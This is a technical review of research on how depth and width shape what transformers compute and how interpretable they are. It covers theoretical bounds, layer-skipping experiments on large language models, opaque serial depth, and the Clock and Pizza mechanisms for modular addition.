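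Sanford and colleagues also argue that the number of layers must grow with log k unless the model is wide. Their argument applies when k grows as a power of the text length, no faster than its square root, and the number of heads times the dimension grows more slowly than k. It relies on an unproved conjecture from distributed computing that machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of communication to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes each.

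*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a similar trade-off without relying on an unproven conjecture, for a task in which the model must apply L functions in sequence. With L + 1 layers, the number of parameters needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the input length, but with L layers it must grow as a power of the length itself. The proof applies to models in which no token attends to later ones. Proving comparable bounds for models in which tokens attend in both directions would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

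Extra heads are an inefficient substitute for layers in the k-hop task. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a one-layer attention-only model with k heads cannot solve k + 1 hops. If it could, it could also tell whether k + 1 bits contain an odd number of ones, which is impossible with k heads. A one-layer model would therefore need at least eight heads to solve eight hops.

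### What the trained models learned

Sanford and colleagues trained small models with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops, using texts of 100 tokens drawn from an alphabet of four. The six-layer model did well on every task, the five-layer model on tasks with up to 8 hops, and the four-layer model on tasks with up to 4. The two-layer model solved the one-hop task but had an error rate of at least 10 percent on anything longer. The theoretical construction lets five layers handle up to 15 hops, so the trained models fell somewhat short of it when the number of hops was between powers of two.

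To see how the six-layer model worked, the researchers compared its attention patterns with the hops in the task. On a 16-hop example, one head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and heads in layers two to six attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. The doubling method calls for 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the model had learned something very similar. Measurements over ten examples gave broadly the same result. The researchers only compared patterns and did not remove heads to test whether the answer depended on them.

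They also trained wider models, with 8 heads per layer instead of 4 and a residual stream of 256 dimensions instead of 128. The extra width helped roughly as much as one more layer but added far more parameters. Adding a fifth layer to the narrow four-layer model raises its parameter count from about 810,000 to 1.01 million, while widening it raises the count to 3.19 million, an increase about 12 times as large. Because the heads and dimensions doubled together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

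It may also make width look more useful than it is. Even the narrow models had more dimensions than the text had tokens, so a position could store much of the preceding text and the MLP could compute the answer from it. That would be harder with longer texts or a larger alphabet.

### Counting within counts

The results so far allow a model to grow with its input. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) examines what a model of fixed size can do on texts of any length. It proves that transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision, except inside attention, are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a small language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add counts and compare them. A program's depth is the number of nested levels of counting, and it matches the number of layers the transformer needs.

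Checking whether brackets are balanced, for example, takes two levels. At the first level, the program compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. It must also check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones partway through, so at the second level it counts the positions where they do.

Yang and colleagues proved that each additional layer makes new tasks possible. Their example is recognising strings by their number of alternating blocks, where "aaabbaa" has three. A transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise strings with exactly k + 1 blocks, but no fixed width lets a transformer with k layers do so for every input length. Width can replace depth when it grows with the input, as in the one-layer induction bound.

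The proof removes one level of counting at a time. It fixes the beginning and end of a string, leaving a long middle stretch in which the innermost comparisons always give the same answer. Replacing those comparisons with constants makes the program one level shallower. The last remaining level depends only on how many of each letter there are, not on their order. It therefore gives the same output whether the middle is b's followed by a's or the same number of each with the a's first, although the two strings have different numbers of blocks.

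The researchers also trained models with 1 to 10 layers to predict which symbols could come next in these strings. This task is easier than recognising the strings, and the theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 blocks. With one layer, a model got every test string with three blocks right but only 22 percent of those with four. With two layers, it got every string with four blocks right and 51 percent of those with five. The theory was less accurate for the deepest model, which had ten layers and got only 62 percent of the strings with twelve blocks right.

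*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that a known construction gives the transformer about two dimensions for each variable in the program. In this framework, the number of variables therefore determines how much width is enough, while the nesting determines how many layers the model needs. A narrower model might still work by storing the variables in nearly perpendicular directions. This is called superposition, and it could make the same program harder to read from the activations.

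### Wide models on graph problems

Graph problems show how far width can replace depth when width can grow with the size of the input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), each token represents one node and lists the nodes it connects to. One task is to tell a single cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2 nodes, which is the problem behind the conjecture about distributed computing. If the conjecture is right and the embedding dimension grows sufficiently more slowly than n, the number of layers must grow with log n. But two layers are enough if the dimension grows in proportion to n, because the graph has only n edges and attention can gather them all into one token, where the MLP can solve the problem.

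Replacing width with depth can also take many layers. Detecting two nodes with edges in both directions between them requires the product of the dimension, heads, precision and layers to grow at least in proportion to n. If the dimension grows only as the square root of n, the number of layers must grow at nearly the same rate. With a constant number of layers, checking whether a set of path fragments forms a tour that uses every edge once needs an even larger dimension, close to n², again assuming the conjecture.

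Yehudai and colleagues also compared five trained models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of 125 dimensions to ten layers of 40. All five were similarly accurate at deciding whether a 100-node graph is connected. The shallow, wide models trained and ran significantly faster, possibly because graphics processors can compute the parts of a layer in parallel but must finish one layer before starting the next. Tasks that involved counting triangles and four-node cycles showed the same trends.

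In the theoretical results, depth is the number of attention layers, and the MLP can compute any function of a single token's vector. In the two-layer solution to the cycle problem, attention only collects the edges, and the MLP determines whether they form one cycle or two. An analyst would have fewer layers to examine but would have to reverse engineer an entire graph algorithm within one of them.

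### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth, a formal measure defined by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids this problem by also counting the operations inside the MLPs. It is based on circuit depth, a standard measure in complexity theory, and the circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a giant lookup table could make almost any computation look shallow.

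Opaque depth counts only the serial steps between points that people can read. An ordinary language model can use its written chain of thought to carry results from one step to the next. For the k-hop task, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k intermediate tokens unless it is very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat such tokens as readable, so an ordinary model's opaque depth covers only the computation that produces one token. If the model instead passed unreadable hidden vectors from step to step, its opaque depth would grow in proportion to the number of steps, while its layer count stayed the same.

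For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These figures assume the longest text each model accepts, but doubling that length adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model.

Layer count is a less precise measure, partly because it depends on what people call a layer. An automatic calculator gave a bound of 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, and 11,268 for the 48-layer, 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The difference in layers accounts for only part of this gap. The bounds also depend on how carefully someone looks for shortcuts, since the calculator's figures for the Gemma models were about 28 percent higher than those worked out by hand.

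Sheffield and colleagues' later version, published by Redwood Research, has a stricter definition of readable steps. Roughly, they must be text from a model that first learned to imitate human writing. A high depth does not always mean a lot of hidden reasoning. The researchers attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unusually high depth to a flaw in their definition, because the depth comes from long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

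### From possible mechanisms to readable ones

Limits on computation can help an analyst rule out explanations. The doubling method can cover at most 7 hops in four layers, so a four-layer model cannot be using it to solve the 16-hop task. Sanford and colleagues' four-layer model still did better than guessing, with an error rate of 61 percent. One of its second-layer heads found the one-hop target, but no head in the later layers clearly matched a longer hop. The researchers suspect the model used its large residual stream and the small alphabet to make informed guesses. The six-layer model was easier to interpret on this task because it had enough layers to learn a regular method.

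However, its heads did not have fixed roles. One head in the sixth layer attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops away, depending on how many hops the task required. An analyst who studied only one version of the task would have described that head's role too narrowly.

Having enough layers also does not determine which mechanism a model learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three induction circuits that compete during training in a three-layer model with one head per layer. To find out which circuit became dominant, the researchers had to track the strengths of the circuits' components in each of 12 training runs. The architecture and task were the same in every run, so a theorem about either could not have predicted the outcome.

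Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether trained models implement the simple programs that they could in theory, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrote each model as a program in RASP, the family of languages that includes C-RASP, then used interventions to find a small part of the program that was sufficient for the task. This often produced a short, readable program when the model also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. The models were small, and the tasks were algorithmic or based on formal languages, for which a short program was likely to exist.

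## How much of their depth do trained language models use?

In theory, five layers are enough to follow a chain of eight hops. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. It could use them for long chains in which each layer builds on the one before, or for a few steps that are each spread over many layers. An analyst's work would be quite different in the two cases.

### Removing and rearranging layers

The first clue came from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting the first layer, however, ruined the predictions.

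From these and other tests, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages. Early layers join tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features that depend on context. From about halfway through the model, many components each promote plausible next tokens, and the last layers remove leftover candidates. The third stage resembles a vote, which would explain why removing one layer rarely changes the result. The researchers called their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. They also suspected that dropout had made GPT-2 more redundant than Pythia.

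Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered blocks of middle layers, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They skipped the block, reversed it, shuffled it, or gave all its layers the same input and averaged the outputs. Median performance on five benchmarks fell gradually as the block grew. Shuffling a block lowered performance less than skipping it, so a layer can use the output of a layer it never followed in training. But replacing the block with copies of the central layer lowered performance far more than skipping it, so the middle layers do different things.

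Mathematics depended more on the order of the layers. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where performance collapsed. In one example, the altered model set up the right calculations but worked out 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

Sun and colleagues also fed the averaged output of the parallel layers back into the same layers several times, so that each layer could use the others' outputs. This improved performance, and larger blocks generally needed more repeats. Some middle layers therefore seem to depend on others, even though the model tolerates a good deal of reordering.

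### A change halfway through

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured these dependences directly. It studied Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, but most detailed results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems.

They first compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream it adds to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The direction of the outputs changed at the same point as the drop, from mostly cancelling what was already in the stream through much of the first half to reinforcing it in the second. Size alone is weak evidence, because the stream grows as layers add to it, so later layers contribute relatively less even in an untrained model.

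The researchers therefore skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and problems, so that even a rarely used dependence would show. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early one did, but it had little effect on later layers, so the late layers work largely independently of one another.

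In another version of the test, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Apart from a few layers at the very top, layers in the second half had almost no effect, so they were evidently not preparing intermediate results for later tokens to use.

The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network, so Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token.

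Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, used all its layers, and its early layers contributed less than its late ones. Information from earlier tokens seemed to accumulate without much further processing until about layer 40, and a single layer then moved most of it to later tokens.

The point of change also depends on the measure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses several measures to locate it in Qwen 2.5 models. Two of these are the layer at which outputs switch from cancelling the residual stream to reinforcing it, and the layer at which the logit lens's five most likely tokens first overlap by more than 30 percent with the model's final five. The table gives both as a share of total depth, measured on a test of everyday reasoning.

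| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Outputs begin to reinforce the stream | Top tokens begin to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 28 | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 40 | 58% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 40 | 69% | 97% |

The first two models have the same number of layers but different widths, and the switch to reinforcement comes at the same layer in both. In the deeper models it comes later, but at a roughly similar fraction of the depth. By the second measure, though, the likely answers become readable only near the end, so it is hard to call half the layers idle. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. By a third measure, the change came at layer 1 for one model on GSM8K, but at layers 20 and 24 for the same model on two other tests.

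### The same computation in smaller steps

If a deeper model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, a shallower model's activations should poorly predict the activations in those layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and measured how well each map predicted the large model's residual stream. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than one that does something entirely new.

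This comparison covers a single pair of models, and the larger one is also wider. A good linear map shows only that two layers hold similar information, which the two models could have computed differently.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, trained small transformers on a task whose steps they knew, predicting the next token in two artificial languages with four levels of grammar. The languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules and words. An optimal predictor takes seven sequential steps, working up from the tokens to the hidden symbols that produced them and then back down to the next token. The activations of an eight-layer transformer matched these steps in order. A sentence and its translation had the most similar activations in the middle layers, where the model represents the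 shared upper levels.

When only the number of layers changed, this pattern stretched to fill the available depth. Models with too few layers for the computation would predict worse, but adding layers beyond the minimum of seven did not change the overall pattern. The evidence comes from comparing activations, without interventions. The training data also affected the number of steps. Without sentences that mixed the two languages, models tended to learn a five-step shortcut that works when the grammar's tree always has the same shape.

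Ordinary language models show similar stretching. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers all turned it by similar small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens, and the rest were mostly the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models, the average angle in a middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. The first and last layers turned the stream by nearly a right angle at every depth, which suggests that they have distinct roles.

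Liu and colleagues then asked what the extra small turns achieve. They fitted the losses of about 200 models with a sum of separate terms for width, depth, training data and unavoidable error:

loss = a / widthᵖ + b / depthᑫ + c / dataʳ + constant

The fitted exponent for depth, q, was 1.2 ± 0.3. If it is close to 1, doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Averaging would produce this result, because when many layers estimate the same thing with independent errors, the mean squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

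The evidence favours averaging, although smaller steps along a smooth path could also reduce the loss. In toy networks that learned to imitate a smooth 128-layer computation, the exponent began near 1 and rose to 3 with enough training. When the computation was jagged, with unrelated weights in each layer, the exponent was about 1. Successive updates in real language models also point in largely unrelated directions, as they would on a jagged path. Layers can average without being copies of one another, and Sun and colleagues' test with the repeated central layer ruled out that they are copies.

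### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use longer chains of computation for hard problems and only refine their guesses on easy text. They tested questions that combine several facts and competition mathematics problems, with 20 examples at each level of difficulty. For each problem they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty.

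They also replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to find out how far into the network the model's answer still depended on that token. In arithmetic problems, Llama's answer depended on all the tokens until about the middle of the network, including those from later steps of the calculation. If the model worked through the steps in successive layers, its answer should have depended on the tokens from later steps into deeper layers. Hu and colleagues likewise found no consistent increase in depth use from everyday reasoning to competition mathematics. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use more depth either.

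These results do not rule out composition. Many of the problems have written solutions, so the model can carry results forward in the text instead of using more layers per token. An efficient method may also need little extra depth. The doubling method described earlier needs only one more layer to go from four hops to eight, and an average over many tokens could easily hide one extra layer in an 80-layer model.

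Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* by requiring a one-token answer. They had models from five model families, with up to 14 billion parameters, complete short stories about chains of 2 to 10 family relations. For example, if Ann has a son called Ben and Ben has a sister called Cara, the correct completion is that Cara is Ann's "daughter".

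In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task. Activation patching, used to trace the effect of changing one relation in a story, showed that most models began to pass the information to other tokens at an earlier layer when the story was longer. Among the simplest stories, the information also reached the final token earlier in longer ones, but this was not the case for stories with a greater mix of relations.

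Training on the task gave clearer results. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, correct answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, especially in the larger models. The retrained models also used much more of their depth to combine information across tokens, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations. When the researchers instead adjusted only the attention weights, through a small set of added parameters, the models kept their language ability and handled the longer chains, and their use of layers changed less.

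Csordás and colleagues saw a similar contrast. The 244-million-parameter models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, although the researchers inspected only four examples by hand. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic made little difference beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer.

The strongest evidence that language models need serial steps is Sun and colleagues' finding that running layers in parallel ruins arithmetic, because it comes from an intervention on an ordinary pretrained model. It shows that the order of layers matters, but not that the model uses many serial steps. Long chains of steps are clearest in models trained for a single task, so researchers who study only those models may overestimate how much of a general language model's depth is used for serial steps.

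### Depth and width at the same size

Models with more layers still tend to perform better. Across 132 models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that layer count predicted performance even after they accounted for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. The models also differ in their data and training, so this does not show that depth caused the better performance.

For *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 models of different shapes on web text. These are their results for the larger ones.

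| Parameters (billions) | Layers | Stream dimensions | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.21 | 12 | 2,560 | 2.847 |
| 1.11 | 24 | 1,792 | 2.821 |
| 1.08 | 48 | 1,280 | 2.839 |
| 1.11 | 80 | 1,024 | 2.978 |
| 3.23 | 16 | 3,840 | 2.553 |
| 3.09 | 40 | 2,432 | 2.519 |
| 2.96 | 72 | 1,792 | 2.681 |
| 6.86 | 32 | 4,096 | 2.298 |
| 6.38 | 64 | 2,816 | 2.417 |

At the largest size, the 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats higher than the 32-layer model's. The deeper model had 7 percent fewer parameters and used 10 percent less compute, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. Judging by the improvement from the best 3-billion-parameter model to the best 7-billion one, a 7 percent difference in size changes the loss by about 0.02 nats. A more serious weakness is that every model used the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some shapes better than others. Fahim and Karim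 also trained each shape only once and tried only two shapes at this size.

They attribute the penalty to a training signal that weakens as it travels back to the early layers, and weakens faster in narrow models. They recommend that the number of layers not exceed about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. For a width of 2,432, that limit is about 19 layers, but their own best model of that width had 40.

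Their scaling law is also doubtful. Under this law, depth should grow in proportion to compute to the power 0.12, and width to the power 0.34, so a model with a thousand times the compute would have about 2.3 times as many layers and be about 10 times as wide. But the derivation assumes that the loss depends on shape only through the total number of parameters, which would make every split between depth and width equally good. Liu and colleagues' fit, with exponents near 1 for both, implies instead that depth and width should grow at nearly the same rate.

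The measured losses are more useful than the law. At about a billion parameters, the 12-layer model's loss was only 0.008 nats higher than the 48-layer model's, though the 12-layer model was 12 percent larger. If shallow models turn out to be easier to reverse engineer, developers might be able to choose them with only slightly worse predictions.

### Tracing a step spread over many layers

Layers that don't use one another's output act like one wide layer. Their contributions add together, so an analyst can ignore most paths that pass through several of them. If the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B are as independent as the skipping tests suggest, the longest paths worth tracing are much shorter than the model's 80 layers.

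Csordás and colleagues also looked for the dependences that remain by subtracting one layer's output from a later layer's input and measuring how much the later layer's output changed, without passing the change any further. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs of layers. Only a few pairs had strong effects on later tokens, and the two layers in a pair were not always close together. The researchers compared these effects to induction heads. The test narrows the search to pairs of layers, but an analyst still has to find the heads and neurons responsible.

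Spreading a step over many layers also makes each part of it harder to detect. Suppose 40 layers each raise the score of the right answer by 0.1, for a total of 4. A search that discards every part with an effect below 0.2 would discard all 40. Removing them together would show that the group matters, but not what each layer adds. If four layers did the same work equally, removing any one would lower the score by 1. Extra depth can therefore make a computation harder to localise even when it adds no new step.

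An analyst could treat the 40 layers as a single component, as long as they do the same job on the inputs being studied. Sun and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 2 7B can run side by side on commonsense questions with a gradual loss of accuracy. An analyst who grouped the layers on that evidence would lose the order that arithmetic depends on.

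## What happened to the modular-addition mechanism when models were deepened or widened?

Researchers can compare how small transformers of different sizes do modular addition. They can't yet compare how an 80-layer language model and a 40-layer version do arithmetic, because nobody has a complete account of how the larger model does it. Modular addition wraps around like a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 when the modulus is 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer performs it. Other researchers have since trained thousands of models on the task with more layers, more neurons or different attention, and their results show how far the one-layer explanation applies to those models.

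### Clock and Pizza

Researchers call the mechanism that Nanda's team described the Clock. The model places every number on a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs and reads off the answer. With modulus p, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the full list of numbers goes around the circle. The embedding of a contains the pair (cos wa, sin wa), and the network combines the two angles through identities such as

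cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c the score

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The identity multiplies parts of one embedding by parts of the other, and attention is the component that makes such multiplication easy. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, took this ability away by making every head give both numbers the same fixed weight. The model still learned the task, but with a different mechanism. It averaged the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Because midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza, the researchers called this mechanism the Pizza. Its score is

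Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

With modulus 12 and frequency 1, each step of 1 is 30 degrees, so in 8 + 6 the 8 sits at 240 degrees and the 6 at 180. The Clock adds these angles to get 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two points, which lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling that angle also gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

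The doubling is necessary because sums with the same answer can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint for 7 + 7 is at 210 degrees and the one for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, but both sums equal 2. The MLP can double an angle t without multiplying anything, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Two of its neurons can together produce an absolute value because each replaces negative values with zero.

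The Pizza algorithm fails when the inputs lie opposite each other on the circle. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is at the centre, so the first factor in the formula is zero and every answer gets the same score. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle in a Pizza model's embeddings, it got only 32.8 percent of sums right.

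### Width and the choice of mechanism

In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs, and trained on 80 percent of them. They varied what they called the attention rate from 0, where every head weights both numbers equally, to 1, where attention works normally. Rates in between blend the two.

Two measurements distinguished the Pizza mechanism from the Clock. In a Pizza but not in a Clock, the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. A Pizza is also symmetric in its inputs, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect on the scores.

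One-layer models mostly learned the Pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones, with a sharp transition between them. As the residual stream was widened from 32 to 512 dimensions, this transition moved to higher attention rates. At 1,024 dimensions, the researchers found a model that used the Pizza even with normal attention, though only after several tries.

They suggest that widening strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight is a single number no matter how long the vectors are. These models had four MLP neurons per residual stream dimension, so the MLP and the stream widened together, while the number of attention heads stayed at four. The experiment therefore cannot show which part of the added width mattered.

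All the models in this comparison answered every validation sum correctly, so accuracy could not be used to identify their mechanisms. But an investigator who knew both formulas could usually tell which one a wider model had learned.

### Fewer circles in deeper models

Extra layers made the known mechanisms harder to recognise. Zhong and colleagues trained models with two, three and four layers, all with a 128-dimensional residual stream, and counted how many of the successful models had circular embeddings, which both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms require.

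| Layers | Stream dimensions | Runs with circular embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 to 512 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 128 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 128 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 128 | 6.08% |

Most of the drop occurred between one and two layers. This comparison does not completely isolate the effect of depth, because the one-layer figure combines models of different widths. About two-thirds of the one-layer models also failed the test, so depth was not the only reason for failure.

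The test is strict. It takes the four directions in which the embeddings of the 59 numbers vary most and calculates what percentage of the variation along each direction a single wave can explain. The four percentages must average at least 99.5 percent. If three directions are perfect waves and a single wave explains 97 percent of the fourth, the average is 99.25 percent and the model fails. The Clock and Pizza models that the researchers studied in detail both scored around 99.8 percent.

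A model that fails the test does not closely match the known starting point for either mechanism, but it may still use an algorithm that people can understand. In some of these models, the embeddings formed a line or a three-dimensional looping curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these models for future study. The test examines only the embeddings, so it does not directly show what the added layers compute. But the two mechanisms were the only ones anyone had described for the task in 2023, and they covered about a third of the one-layer models and about a tenth of the deeper ones.

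### A common algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied that all these networks, whether they have one layer or four, use the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be in the series 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be in the series 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both series is 10. Each series is a coset, a set of numbers separated by equal steps.

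A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up like this, but waves can produce something similar. The Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely has neurons with frequency 15. Since 15 × 4 = 60, one more than 59, the wave returns to almost the same height after four numbers. If these neurons give their highest score to the answer 20, they give nearly the same score to 16 and 24, and slightly less to 12 and 28. The neurons can narrow the answer to this set of numbers, called an approximate coset, but can barely distinguish 20 from 24.

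The model's other frequencies, 3 and 17, distinguish 20 from 24. If each frequency contributes a wave with a height of 1 at the right answer, the total at 20 is 3. At 24, frequency 15 contributes 0.99, but frequency 17 contributes only 0.57 and frequency 3 only 0.29, for a total of about 1.86.

A network needs few frequencies for this to work. McCracken and colleagues estimate, using a partly heuristic argument, that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, five randomly chosen frequencies would have about an even chance of putting every wrong answer at least 0.8 below the right answer's score of 5.

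On this account, the Clock and the Pizza combine the inputs differently within one frequency, but both find the answer by combining several frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, also describes this account as unifying the known algorithms for addition.

### Wider layers have simpler neurons

To test the effect of width, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 models of each type with 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 neurons in a single hidden layer. They changed only the number of neurons and kept the embeddings at 128 dimensions. In the narrower layers, some neurons carried a second frequency. As the layers widened, these second frequencies faded and a single sine wave described each neuron better. An analyst would have 32 times as many neurons to examine in the widest models as in the narrowest, but each neuron would be simpler, and the analyst could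 study all those with the same frequency as a group.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains what such a group does. In the paper's networks, which had no attention, each of the 512 neurons settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies available for modulus 23. Each neuron's output contains unwanted terms as well as the useful wave, but the neurons in a group have their peaks spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted terms cancel when the output layer adds them up. The researchers found this pattern whenever the layer was wide enough and training went well.

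*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how having many neurons helps one-layer transformers with constant attention. It treats each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve. The rectangles' total area approximates the area under the curve, and with infinitely many neurons it would be exactly proportional to cos w(a + b − c). In the paper's main model, which had 512 neurons, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 percent.

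The researchers also calculated an upper limit on this error directly from the weights, without trying every pair of inputs. The limit was much looser, at 48 to 70 percent, but still low enough to show that the explanation captured something real about the weights. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights.

Yip and colleagues also found that "Pizza" was an incomplete description of their main model, even though it had only one layer. The Pizza formula explained 86 percent of the variation in the model's scores, while the Clock formula explained 98 percent, although constant attention should have favoured the Pizza. The Clock formula fit better because most neurons had a small second wave at twice the main frequency. This wave raised the score of the right answer for inputs on opposite sides of the circle, where the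 Pizza is weakest.

### Deeper models have fewer frequencies but more complicated neurons

McCracken and colleagues found the largest effect of depth in MLPs without attention or learned embeddings, where each number has its own input (one-hot encoding). With one hidden layer, these networks used all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies for modulus n, or 29 for modulus 59. Adding a second hidden layer reduced the number to the order of log n, which left far fewer groups of neurons to explain.

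In networks without learned embeddings, adding layers reduced the number of frequencies. Learned embeddings caused the same reduction in a network with only one hidden layer, and adding layers to a network that already had them lowered the number only slightly. Transformers already have learned embeddings, so they have little to gain from this effect of depth.

The deeper networks used fewer frequencies but separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the later layers repeat the first layer's calculation and so correct its errors. They do not know why the number of frequencies falls.

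In transformers, neurons above the first layer were harder to describe. The input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t)

where s and t shift the two waves. This is a first-order term, because it treats a and b separately. Above the first layer, some neurons instead follow a wave in a + b, such as cos w(a + b), which already represents the answer. This is a second-order term. Other neurons combine both kinds.

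The researchers tested these descriptions by replacing the neurons' inputs with values from the best-fitting formula and checking whether the network still got every answer right. In MLPs with up to four hidden layers, first-order terms were enough in every layer. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer, and later layers needed both kinds of term. When the formula included both, the networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of learning rates and strengths of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

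These training settings also affected the second layer. Almost all its neurons could be first-order, but only in a small part of the range the researchers tested. The number of layers is therefore not enough to predict what kind of neuron an analyst will find in each one.

### The shape of the activations

In December 2025, the two lead researchers of that study published another with colleagues. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs formed across all 3,481 pairs of numbers. A true Clock should produce a circle in the first layer because only the sum of the angles matters, while a Pizza should produce a filled disc because the midpoints lie inside the circle.

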